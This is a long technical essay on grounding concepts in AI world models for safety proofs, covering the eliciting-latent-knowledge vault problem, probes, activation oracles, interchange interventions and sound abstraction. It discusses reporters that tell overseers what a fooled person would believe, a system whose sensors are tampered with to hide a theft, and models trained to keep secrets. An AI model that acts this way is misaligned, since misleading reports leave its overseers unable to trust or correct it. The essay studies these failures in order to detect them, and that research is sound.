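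Five to ten extractors are enough in practice, but training them takes five to ten times as much computation as training one. A newer method, NeSyDM, trains a single model that fills in the concepts step by step. In experiments, its confidence reflected its accuracy at least as well as that of BEARS, and its concepts were at least as accurate on unfamiliar data.

For this to work, the model has to represent dependencies between concepts. Suppose two bits differ, and the network cannot determine whether they are (1,0) or (0,1). It should give each possibility a probability of 0.5. A model that treats the bits as independent can only give each bit a 0.5 chance of being 1, which also gives (0,0) and (1,1) a probability of 0.25 each. Those two combinations produce the wrong label, so the model cannot express uncertainty about the concepts without becoming uncertain about the answer. Many systems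 assume independence because it makes the calculations faster. BEARS avoids this problem by averaging several such models, and NeSyDM does so by filling in the concepts over several steps.

Uncertainty also helps people decide what to label. Engineers need fewer labels when they choose the concepts BEARS is least certain about than when they rely on an ordinary network's confidence. In the driving example, they would label pedestrians and red lights, but not green lights.

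Agreement between the extractors is weaker evidence than disagreement. If the task has no shortcuts, all extractors that fit the labels perfectly must agree, but they can also agree because they all learned the same shortcut. This can realistically happen when one shortcut is much simpler than the alternatives, as with odd and even digits. When Bortolotti and colleagues applied BEARS to that task with learned rules, the concept F1 rose from 0.07 to 0.30, so most of the error remained.

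## Training a translator when people cannot check its answers

The most reliable remedies for reasoning shortcuts require people to label the concepts in a scene correctly, which they can't do when the world model has information they lack. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI system operates complicated machinery to protect a diamond. A predictor receives the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People then judge from the predicted video whether the diamond is safe.

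Some action sequences would let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows old footage of it. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must account for the tampering, so its latent state probably distinguishes a real diamond from a picture of one. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a reporter, an additional network that reads the latent state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?". In the terms used so far, a reporter is a grounding that accepts questions in ordinary language.

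### Two world models with the same observations

Suppose people describe the vault with states from a set H, and the predictor describes it with latent states from a set Z. For simplicity, a state here covers a whole episode, from the first action to the last frame of video. H and Z may have no variables in common, but both models produce the same kind of observation. If Ω is the set of possible videos, each model has a function that gives the video for each of its states:

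O_H: H → Ω and O_Z: Z → Ω.

The human model also has a probability distribution P_H, which covers both how things usually are and how they usually change.

The predicate p, "the diamond is in the vault", is a function on H, because people defined it in their own terms. To evaluate it in a latent state z, a reporter needs a translation c from Z to H:

g(z) = p(c(z)).

This translation may be complicated. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". Then c has to search the points for the diamond and choose the matching value. It also discards whatever the human model leaves out, such as the details of an infection when the predictor tracks bacteria and people only have the concept "ill".

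A reporter can also answer without c. It can compute the video O_Z(z) and work out what a person would conclude from it:

g*(z) = 1 when P_H(p is true | the video is O_Z(z)) > 1/2.

Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that computes g a direct translator, and one that computes g* a human simulator. They agree as long as the video is not misleading:

| What the latent state encodes | Video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
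|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | Diamond | yes | yes |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | Empty pedestal | no | no |
| Diamond stolen, photograph taped over the lens | Diamond, with the edge of the paper visible | no | no |
| Diamond stolen, camera hacked to show old footage | Diamond | no | yes |

People can label the first three kinds of episode correctly, and both reporters match every label, so more labels of these kinds would not separate them. If one training video in a thousand comes from a hacked camera, the labellers will mark it "yes" because they see a diamond. The direct translator then fails to match 0.1% of the labels, while the human simulator matches them all, so training favours the human simulator.

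Here the predictor already has the information missing from the video, though better sensors might also help. The first and last episodes produce the same video but have different latent states, because the latent state also reflects the actions. A correct grounding therefore exists, but it is hard to find because the labels fit a wrong one equally well.

### Labels from better-informed people

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method once they can describe one plausible predictor for which it would produce a human simulator. Such a counterexample shows that the method is not guaranteed to work, but does not show that it would fail on a real network.

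One proposal is to have a person operate the vault and label the outcome herself. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong and would label the diamond safe. The operator knows she tampered with the camera, so a reporter that predicts the observer's answer will contradict her label. However, a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses, will match her labels. This second reporter fails only on attacks beyond human knowledge, such as one that uses an unfamiliar physical effect in transistors, and no human operator can provide examples of those.

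AI assistants might extend human knowledge until it includes such attacks. But acquiring knowledge by training a network can take far fewer resources than acquiring it through science. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may need much less computation than one that can also explain to people why a particular protein folds as it does. The assistants could then fall behind the predictor with any realistic amount of computation.

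A more speculative method, imitative generalization, searches for the change to people's world model that most improves their predictions, then has them use the improved model to label episodes. But the model that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond", so people who adopted it could predict the video and still not know how to label it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also notes that better human oversight may not be enough, and that training may need some form of regularisation. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead tries to use differences in oversight. It trains a language model on labels produced under oversight of varying quality, with the quality given as an input, and then asks for the answers an ideal evaluator would give. But people cannot provide oversight that good, and the labels are equally consistent with "a very careful person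 watching the video" and "someone who knows what happened".

### Penalties and consistency checks

If the labels cannot separate the two reporters, training might still favour the direct translator by penalising some property of the human simulator, such as its size. A human simulator has to contain the whole human world model, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's model and the human one. If the human model takes B bits to specify and the dictionary takes D bits, a penalty on size favours the direct translator when D is less than B. But B stays the same when engineers build a larger predictor, whereas D may grow with every layer of abstraction between the predictor's variables and human ones.

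A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness. The human simulator must draw inferences across the human model to answer even one question, while the direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. But with 10^13 variables in the predictor, looking up the relevant ones could take longer than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues think this approach is more promising than the others, because a clever choice of training questions might make the simulation slow enough for the penalty to favor the direct translator.

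Another penalty discourages a reporter from using variables that the predictor computes late. The theft happens before the final video, so a direct translator can answer early, whereas a human simulator seems to need the video. The penalty fails if a robber first hacks the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Hacking the camera ensures that people will believe the diamond is safe, but doesn't determine whether it is. A reporter that stops as soon as it can determine either fact therefore answers "yes" too early.

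Engineers could also penalise a reporter for working with many different predictors. A direct translator depends on the details of one predictor's variables, while a human simulator works with any predictor that produces video. A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by checking whether it is attached to the expected predictor and producing nonsense if it is not. This check is easy if the predictor has a short description, such as a simulation of many atoms under a few physical laws.

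Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across episodes. If the photograph over the lens slips by a millimetre and its edge comes into view, the human simulator's answer changes from "yes" to "no", while the direct translator's answer stays the same because the diamond was gone in both cases. A reporter could pass this test by learning to give answers that look consistent to people, which may again be easier than translating. Applying the test directly to latent states also requires a measure of how close states are to each other, and distance between activations need not correspond to distance in the world. Christiano and colleagues consider their own counterexample to consistency checks far from conclusive.

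The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding a reporter for answers that are hard to predict from the video, because a human simulator always gives the same answer for a given video, while a direct translator's answer varies with the latent state behind it. But a reporter can earn this reward by using the latent state as a source of random numbers. If people think that a video of a diamond is genuine with probability 0.99, the reporter can answer "no" for an arbitrary 1% of the latent states that produce it, regardless of whether the diamond was stolen.

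In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case. The 2025 safety report still describes the underlying difficulty as open, because researchers have trouble distinguishing what a model itself represents as true from what it represents a simulated person as believing.

### The argument against a guaranteed translator

In *Implications of automated ontology identification*, Flint and colleagues ask what would follow if someone did find a method with a guarantee. Let C be a set of cases in which a question has a true yes-or-no answer, and let Y be the cases where the answer is "yes". Let E be an easy set, which people can recognise and in which they always answer correctly. A reporter outputs "yes" for some set of cases B. From labels in E alone, an automated ontology identifier must always find a reporter with two properties:

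- Safety: B lies inside Y, so a "yes" is never wrong. A wrong "no" is acceptable.
- Generalisation: B includes at least one case outside E.

Either property is easy to achieve alone. A reporter that always outputs "no" is safe, and one that outputs random answers generalises.

Together they allow a process that repeats. The first reporter outputs "yes" for a set B₁, and since it is never wrong, engineers can treat those cases as labelled:

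E₁ = E₀ ∪ B₁.

They then train another predictor, perhaps on different sensors, and apply the identifier again with E₁ as the easy set. Each round adds at least one case. If they can always find a suitable predictor, the process can stop only when nothing is left to add, and the combined reporter then answers every case in C correctly. Flint and colleagues describe this point as E = C, but the process adds only "yes" cases, so E can't equal C if some hard cases have the answer "no". The process should instead stop once E contains all of Y. The conclusion still holds, because the combined reporter then outputs "yes" throughout Y and "no" everywhere else.

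Flint and colleagues find this conclusion implausible because people adjust their concepts to suit their purposes when something unfamiliar happens. If a surgical robot turned a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules, the dog would seem perfectly healthy but would starve because its body could not use ordinary food, while a mirrored diamond would still be a perfectly good diamond. A reporter would need to know what people want from dogs and diamonds to tell that mirroring matters for "healthy dog" but not for "diamond in the vault", and the easy labels contained only answers to factual questions. Flint and colleagues conclude that no identifier can have both properties when it learns from a finite, easy dataset. They describe their argument as informal and say they have not proved impossibility.

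The argument assumes that the question has a true answer in every case in C. It also assumes that the engineers keep finding predictors with a "useful computation", meaning that some simple function of the predictor's intermediate values is safe and generalises. Flint and colleagues do not define "simple" or prove that the process ends. It must end if C is finite, but it may take as many rounds as there are hard cases.

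If C is infinite, the process may never reach the difficult cases. A reader's reply to *Implications of automated ontology identification* gives the example of deciding whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, where the easy set contains simple essays of up to 100,000 characters. A reporter could learn to ignore one space at the end of an essay, then two, then three. Every round adds new cases and every answer is correct, but the process never reaches a difficult essay. Flint and colleagues accept that they may need a stronger requirement, for example that each round solves a fixed percentage of the remaining cases.

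Other readers object that the meaning of C changes during the argument. At first C contains only cases with a clear answer, but the mirrored dog is interesting because its answer is unclear. A reporter could output "ambiguous" for such cases, and a planner could choose plans that leave the diamond unambiguously in the vault. This works well for plans far from the boundary, but it does not help a reporter find the boundary, and a person who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would label the dog healthy without hesitation.

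Another objection is that repeated rounds cannot create information, because the original data already implied any label that can be derived from it. Flint and colleagues agree, but reply that the rounds might be steps in one long calculation, and that nobody has shown how much the original labels imply.

A simpler argument from the same discussion seems to me the strongest. If two possible meanings of a question fit all the labels and all the engineers' assumptions but give different answers for some case, a reporter that is never wrong cannot output "yes" for that case. In general, if M is the set of meanings that remain possible, B can include only cases where every meaning in M gives "yes". Flint and colleagues object that this would make ordinary machine learning impossible too, but ordinary machine learning doesn't require a guarantee against ever being wrong. In the vault, "the camera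 shows a diamond" remains a possible meaning until something rules it out, so a safe reporter has to output "no" when the camera is hacked.

On this view, a safe translator can generalise a little without paradox, and it stops when the remaining meanings disagree about every further case. The guarantee is no stronger than the assumptions that ruled out the other meanings, such as that the correct grounding is simple.

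Weakening safety to 99% also removes the paradox, but it makes repetition unreliable. If each round has an independent 99% chance of adding only correct labels, 100 rounds have a 37% chance of introducing no errors. Flint and colleagues suggest keeping only the cases on which several reporters agree. As with a controller and its specification network, this helps only to the extent that the reporters' errors differ. Another reader points out that the reporters could all be wrong about the same 1%, even if one uses a camera and another a microphone.

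### Probes trained on easy cases or without labels

Without a guarantee, engineers can still test whether a translator trained on easy cases works on hard ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues did this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), using language models that judge whether statements are true. They simulated a lack of human supervision by withholding the labels for a hard task during training and using them only to score the result.

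Researchers trained one linear probe on labelled comparisons of numbers, hoping that the direction it found would also separate true from false statements on harder subjects. Other probes used no labels. Contrast-consistent search, for example, presents each statement once with "Yes" appended and once with "No", and looks for a direction in which the two activations give confident and opposite answers. Many properties besides truth can produce opposite answers, so the direction it finds depends on which property the model represents most prominently.

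In one test, researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of school maths problems. Adding a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by over ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The effect of the character's opinion is a small-scale version of the human simulator problem, because a probe can track what someone believes instead of what is true.

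The results were worse on statements by politicians and other public figures. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the output of nearly every method matched the statement's political leaning more closely than its accuracy. The only exceptions were probes that combined many directions.

Canavan and colleagues also tested whether methods could rank safe computer commands above malicious ones when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe example scores higher than a randomly chosen malicious one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, which means it misordered about one pair in eight, but it reached only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version. No other method exceeded 0.75.

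The methods' confidence was not a reliable guide to which answers to trust. The researchers mixed the maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed truth value. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but every method assigned almost as much confidence to the value judgements as to the maths solutions. Combining several probes, or combining labelled easy cases with unlabelled hard ones, helped in some tests but not in others.

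These figures probably overstate how well the unsupervised probes work, because the researchers used true labels to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true". But they did not test methods that retrain the whole model, and some of their datasets are artificial. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the labels that revealed them here.

### Networks that describe activations in words

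A probe answers one question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about the activations of another copy of the same model. To build the input, they write a question with a placeholder for each activation vector v. After an early layer of the oracle, they add the vector to the oracle's own activation h at that position, scaled to the same length:

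h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

Training used about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions given to the other model. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its tone was positive. In the rest, it predicted the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. Training took 10 hours of processor time for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours for a 70-billion-parameter model.

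To obtain questions with known answers, the researchers used models that others had trained to keep a secret, and trained some models on new facts themselves. These are some of the results:

| What the oracle had to find | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction that the model follows | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method that reads activations |
| A secret word that the model hints at | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations |
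| Facts about invented people, open models | about 14% | about 5% for an untrained oracle |
| Facts about invented people, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35% | – |

The oracles did better than earlier methods with much less effort per task, but most of their answers in three of the four rows were wrong. Some of the errors on invented people may come from the models under study. When asked directly, those models answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but were close to chance on yes-or-no versions, so they may not have encoded the facts robustly. Karvonen and colleagues also report that the oracles often guess wrong and usually answer even when their confidence is low, because they were never trained to express uncertainty.

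High accuracy also would not show that an oracle reports what the model knows. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) discusses text inversion, where an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and answers from that text alone. This is the human simulator's method with text in place of video. In the vault example, such an oracle would reconstruct the footage of the diamond and answer "yes". Training an oracle to predict neighbouring words may encourage text inversion, since that task rewards reconstruction.

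The secrets and the invented people are a partial safeguard because the text did not contain the answers. For example, it gave a person's name but not the favourite food that the oracle had to find. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes better conversational data, activations from several layers and positions, and a stronger injected signal, but predicts that these changes will only partly solve the problems. When the answer can be worked out from the text, accuracy alone does not show which method an oracle uses. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the answer changes as it should under the intended meaning.

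## Testing a translation by intervening on the network

A probe finds something in the activations that correlates with a concept, but the network may not use it to represent that concept. Suppose most pedestrians in the labelled scenes are on zebra crossings. A probe for pedestrians could read a variable for the painted stripes and classify nearly every test scene correctly, while the world model's predictions depend on another variable that responds to the pedestrians themselves. The probe would then miss a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars, even though the network encodes her.

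*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions for an internal variable to represent a property. The variable must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the variable to be wrong. A probe tests only the first condition. To test the second, researchers change the variable, leave the other activations alone, and check whether the output changes as it should if the variable means "pedestrian".

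### The commuting condition

The theory of causal abstraction makes this test precise. It compares two causal models, each of which has a set of variables and a rule for computing each variable from others. The detailed model L is the network, with one variable per neuron. The abstract model H is a short algorithm with named variables such as ped. An intervention overrides a variable's rule, for example by fixing the variable at 0. There are two translations: τ converts the network's values into values of the named variables, and ω converts interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H abstracts L if

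τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i in the set under study, where Run gives the values of all variables once the computation has finished. The left side is the result of intervening on the network, running it and then translating. The right side is the result of translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement does not show where the network represents each named variable. Constructive abstraction adds that information by giving each named variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the group for the named variable "x₁ and x₂ are the same" has two neurons, which compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The variable is 1 when the two activations are equal, so neither neuron represents it alone.

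### An interchange intervention on the vehicle

To intervene, researchers usually run the network on a base input and a source input, replace part of the base activations with the corresponding part of the source activations, and let the network finish. They make the same replacement for the named variable in the algorithm, then compare the network's output with the algorithm's.

The rule from the driving example, stop = ped ∨ red, can be compared with a network that stops the car when z₁ + z₂ is above 0.5. Neuron z₁ responds to pedestrians and z₂ to red lights. A third neuron, z₃, also responds to pedestrians but has no effect on the output. The base scene shows a pedestrian at a green light, with activations (0.9, 0.1, 0.8), so z₁ + z₂ is 1.0 and the car stops. The source scene is an empty road with a green light, with activations (0.1, 0.0, 0.1).

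In the algorithm, ped changes from 1 to its source value, 0, while red stays at 0, so the answer changes to "go". The network gives the same answer only if the researchers swap z₁:

| Neuron proposed as ped | Activations after the swap | z₁ + z₂ | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.2 | go |
| z₂ | (0.9, 0.0, 0.8) | 0.9 | stop |
| z₃ | (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.0 | stop |

A probe on z₃ would have worked well, because z₃ is 0.8 in one scene and 0.1 in the other.

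Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. With four kinds of scene (empty road, red light, pedestrian, both), there are 16 pairs of base and source. Swapping z₁ gives matching outputs in all 16 pairs, swapping z₂ in 10 and swapping z₃ in 12. The neuron z₃ does nothing, but its IIA is still 75% because many swaps should not change the action. An IIA therefore means little without the score of an irrelevant variable for comparison.

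The result also depends on which pairs the researchers choose, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory does not specify which interventions to test. Suppose z₁ stays low for a person pushing a bicycle, and one source scene in a thousand shows such a person. The IIA for "pedestrian" can still be 99.9%, while an algorithm whose variable means "pedestrian without a bicycle" reaches 100%, so the unintended concept scores as the better translation.

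Geiger and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for networks that make occasional mistakes. An algorithm with the mistakes built in fits such a network perfectly, but under that algorithm the network never misrepresents anything. They suggest preferring the simpler algorithm, or the one towards which the larger system corrects its errors. An engineer can more directly examine the swaps where the network and the algorithm disagree, since these show where z₁ and "pedestrian" differ. However, the test scenes must include people with bicycles whom someone has labelled as pedestrians, because the algorithm takes the value of ped from those labels. The test therefore doesn't help with cases that people cannot judge, such as the hacked camera in the vault.

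### Searching for an alignment

Real networks rarely reserve one neuron for each concept. If p stands for the pedestrian and r for the red light, two neurons might hold

h₁ = (p + r)/√2 and h₂ = (r − p)/√2.

Swapping either neuron changes both concepts, p and r. After a 45-degree rotation, one coordinate is p and the other is r, so researchers can swap them separately.

Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically. It applies an invertible function φ, the alignment map, to the activations of both inputs, replaces a fixed number of the base's coordinates with the source's, applies the inverse of φ, and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts φ, but not the network, until the outputs match the algorithm's as closely as possible. Researchers then measure the IIA on new pairs. According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), this search made interchange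 interventions practical for large language models.

In a standard test case, a network must decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, that is, whether (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). The natural algorithm computes the two equalities and compares them. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers could not match this algorithm to groups of neurons in a trained network, but could after rotating the network's activation space.

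*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) repeated this experiment on a three-layer network. With rotations, the IIA was substantially lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would suggest that the network no longer kept the two equalities separate there. With a flexible nonlinear map, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The conclusion about the third layer therefore depended on which maps the researchers allowed.

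### When the map supplies the algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove that, without a restriction on φ, the test accepts any algorithm for the task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text or for images whose pixels take finitely many values.
- Every layer preserves all information about the input, so two different inputs never have the same hidden state.
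- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron and leave at least one spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, some alignment map makes the network and the algorithm agree after every interchange intervention. Because each input has its own hidden state, the map can in effect look up the input and set one coordinate to the value the algorithm's variable should have. A swap can then create a combination of coordinates that no single input produces. The inverse map can send this combination to a hidden state from which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Because the map computes the variable, the network need not contain it in any useful sense.

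The experiments went further than the theorem, because they included networks that could not do the task. On the equality task, the most flexible map reached an IIA above 80% on a network with its random initial weights. The experiments also covered Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable recorded the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. An engineer with a similarly flexible map could probably find a "pedestrian" variable in an untrained driving model.

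A perfect map may be hard to find even if it exists. For an algorithm that copies x₁ before comparing anything, the IIA stayed at about 50% with every type of map, probably because the nonlinear map was too small. Maps can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. When the training and test sentences used different names, the IIA on the test sentences was low. This suggests checking a map for a pedestrian variable by fitting it on some kinds of pedestrians and testing it on others.

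A high IIA is therefore evidence about the network only to the extent that the allowed maps could have failed. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, roughly in step with the model's ability, while an eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly 100% from the start. Rotations often failed, but some networks encode concepts nonlinearly, and allowing only rotations would miss those concepts. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had the same problem when they argued about how complex a probe may be, and they never settled it.

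### Spurious variables with linear maps

Even linear maps can connect things that are separate in the network. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, ask whether the gender of a sentence's subject controls the number of the verb. In English it does not, since "the man" and "the woman" both take "is". They imagine adding to a language model a neuron that encodes gender and has no effect on anything, like z₃ in the vehicle.

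Let g be that neuron, with −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and let n be the variable that determines the verb, with −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". For "the man", (g, n) is (−1, −1), and for "the woman" it is (1, −1). Now choose the linear map

a = g and b = n − g.

When the base is "the man", a = −1 and b = 0. Replacing a with its value from "the woman", which is 1, and inverting the map gives g = 1 and n = b + g = 1, so the model continues with "are". Gender then appears to control the verb, although only the map connects them.

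*Parasite Features* defines a parasite feature as a variable that combines one direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. The paper proves that an invertible linear map can always join two such directions if the inputs separate clearly enough, and that a rotation can do so under stricter conditions.

The researchers also found a potentially misleading case, in which swapping a variable had the expected effect even though the model probably did not use that variable. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a published benchmark included the hypothesis that language models do this too. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, but earlier work had found no rotation that isolated a "carry" variable. A rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates did isolate one, and swapping it changed the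 tens digit as expected. But when the researchers deleted those two dimensions from the activations, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with about 99.1% when they deleted two random dimensions. This is strong evidence that the model did not use the variable, but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

An engineer should run the same deletion test on a proposed pedestrian variable. If the world model predicts braking and swerving just as well without it, the variable is probably not how the model represents pedestrians.

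Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. Makelov and colleagues earlier described a similar illusion, in which a swap works through a pathway that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so overlap alone does not show that a variable is spurious. *Parasite Features* accepts that joined directions need not be perpendicular and relies instead on whether they are causally unrelated, which is hard to define for a neural network.

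### Several perfect explanations of one network

Even a test that strictly limits the maps can accept many incompatible answers. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They wrote two different algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

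They also worked in the opposite direction, first finding parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then interpreting the neurons in them. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

The median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of perfect mappings, at least up to four functions, much as additional tasks reduce reasoning shortcuts. These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might behave differently. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

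Wu and colleagues defended alignment search by arguing that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a language model, but less convincing for a grounding. Two groundings may both score 100% on the tested scenes and still give different results for a person with a bicycle, and a safety proof needs the one that is correct in that case.

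Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network with a symmetry that swaps two minimal explanations, so no criterion that respects the symmetry can choose between them. Geiger and colleagues would judge the allowed translations partly by how well the resulting explanations generalise and predict. For a specification, that again means testing the translation on new kinds of scenes with reliable labels.

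### Sound abstraction

A safety proof does not need an abstract model that matches the detailed one exactly. It needs one that leaves nothing out. Dalrymple and colleagues define this requirement, sound abstraction, for models with probabilities. In a simpler version without them, each detailed state x has an abstract name a(x), and the condition is

if x → x′ is a possible step in the detailed model, then a(x) → a(x′) is a possible step in the abstract one.

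Causal abstraction requires that taking a detailed step and then translating give the same result as translating first and then taking an abstract step. Here, the first result only has to be one of those the abstract model allows. The abstract model may also allow steps that never happen in the detailed one.

Consider a detailed model of a car at a crossing:

| Detailed state | Possible next states | Abstract name |
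|---|---|---|
| 1: car 40 metres away, crossing empty | 2 | Approaching |
| 2: car 20 metres away, crossing empty | 3, 4 | Approaching |
| 3: car waiting, pedestrian on the crossing | 4 | Waiting |
| 4: car on the crossing, nobody else there | 1 | Clear |
| 5: car driving into a pedestrian | 5 | Collision |

After state 4, the car approaches the next crossing. The abstract model needs these steps:

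- Approaching → Approaching, Waiting or Clear
- Waiting → Clear
- Clear → Approaching
- Collision → Collision

The abstract car can do things that the detailed one cannot, such as approaching forever. But it never reaches Collision from Approaching, and a verifier can prove this by checking four names instead of five states. In a realistic model, the verifier might check a few thousand names instead of billions of states.

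The proof carries over to the detailed model. If the detailed car could go from state 1 to state 5, each step would have a counterpart in the abstract model, so the abstract car could go from Approaching to Collision, which the verifier has shown is impossible. However, the detailed model can have properties that the verifier can't prove from the abstract one. The detailed car always gets past the crossing, but the abstract car may approach forever, so a verifier that used the abstract model would fail to prove that the car makes progress and could report a failure that can't happen in the detailed model.

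If an abstract model leaves out behaviour, a verifier can report that an unsafe system is safe. For example, if the road is icy and the car may slide from state 2 into state 5, a sound abstract model must include a step from Approaching to Collision. Without that step, the verifier would wrongly report that the car is safe. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) cannot replace the soundness condition, because it counts harmless extra behaviour and dangerous missing behaviour equally.

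Being free to include extra steps also helps when nobody can predict what people will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model can list possible human behaviours and that the verifier can check each one. In the example, the pedestrian may or may not step out in state 2, and the proof holds without any estimate of how likely each option is.

The argument about state 5 also relied on every detailed state with a collision being named Collision. Suppose the real car can also go from state 2 to a state 6, in which it drives into a person pushing a bicycle, and from there to state 1. If the translation does not detect the person, it names state 6 Clear. The step from 2 to 6 then becomes Approaching → Clear, and the step from 6 to 1 becomes Clear → Approaching. The abstract model already contains both steps, so it is still a sound abstraction, and the proof that the car never reaches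 Collision is still valid.

If state 6 had the correct name, the abstract model would need a step from Approaching to Collision, and the verifier would find the accident immediately. The soundness condition cannot reveal the mistake because it checks only whether the steps between names are complete.

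## Translating between two models without labels

The soundness condition applies to a translation that somebody has already chosen. Researchers have tried two theoretical approaches to deriving the translation from the models themselves, without labelled scenes. If either approach worked for safety terms, it would help most in scenes that people cannot judge, such as the one with the hacked camera. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed an algorithm that searches for the translation under which two models behave most alike. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved which variables must carry over between two models that make the same predictions.

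### Matching two models by their behaviour

De Blanc considers an agent whose goal is defined in one model of the world and who then replaces that model with a better one. He calls this an ontological crisis, because the goal may have no clear meaning in the new model. For example, an agent might have to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms. De Blanc rejects defining the goal only by sensor readings, which stay the same in both models, because people care about the room itself and an agent can tamper with its sensors.

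His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. Two kinds of matrix describe a model with n states and s possible readings:

- T^x is an n × n matrix for each action x. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that x leads from state j to state i.
- A is an s × n matrix. The entry in row k and column j is the probability that state j produces reading k.

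The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Both have the same actions and readings.

The translation φ is a matrix with a row for each old state and a column for each new one. Each column lists the probabilities that its new state corresponds to each old state. If a row vector p gives the truth value of a predicate in each old state, pφ gives its value in each new state. A second matrix, φ⁻¹, translates in the other direction, but it need not be an exact inverse of φ.

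A good translation lets each model simulate the other. To predict the effect of action x in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, take the step there and translate back, so φ⁻¹T₀^xφ should be close to T₁^x. The readings should match too, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. With the same requirements in the other direction, the algorithm minimises

Σₓ D(T₁^x ‖ φ⁻¹T₀^xφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀^x ‖ φT₁^xφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

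D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. For two distributions a and b it equals Σ a log₂(a/b), which is zero when they are equal and grows as b becomes a worse prediction of a. (The printed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ where A₀φ stands here, and a similar term in the other direction. Those products are impossible because the matrices have incompatible sizes, and de Blanc's text describes the version above.)

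### A corridor with one more cell

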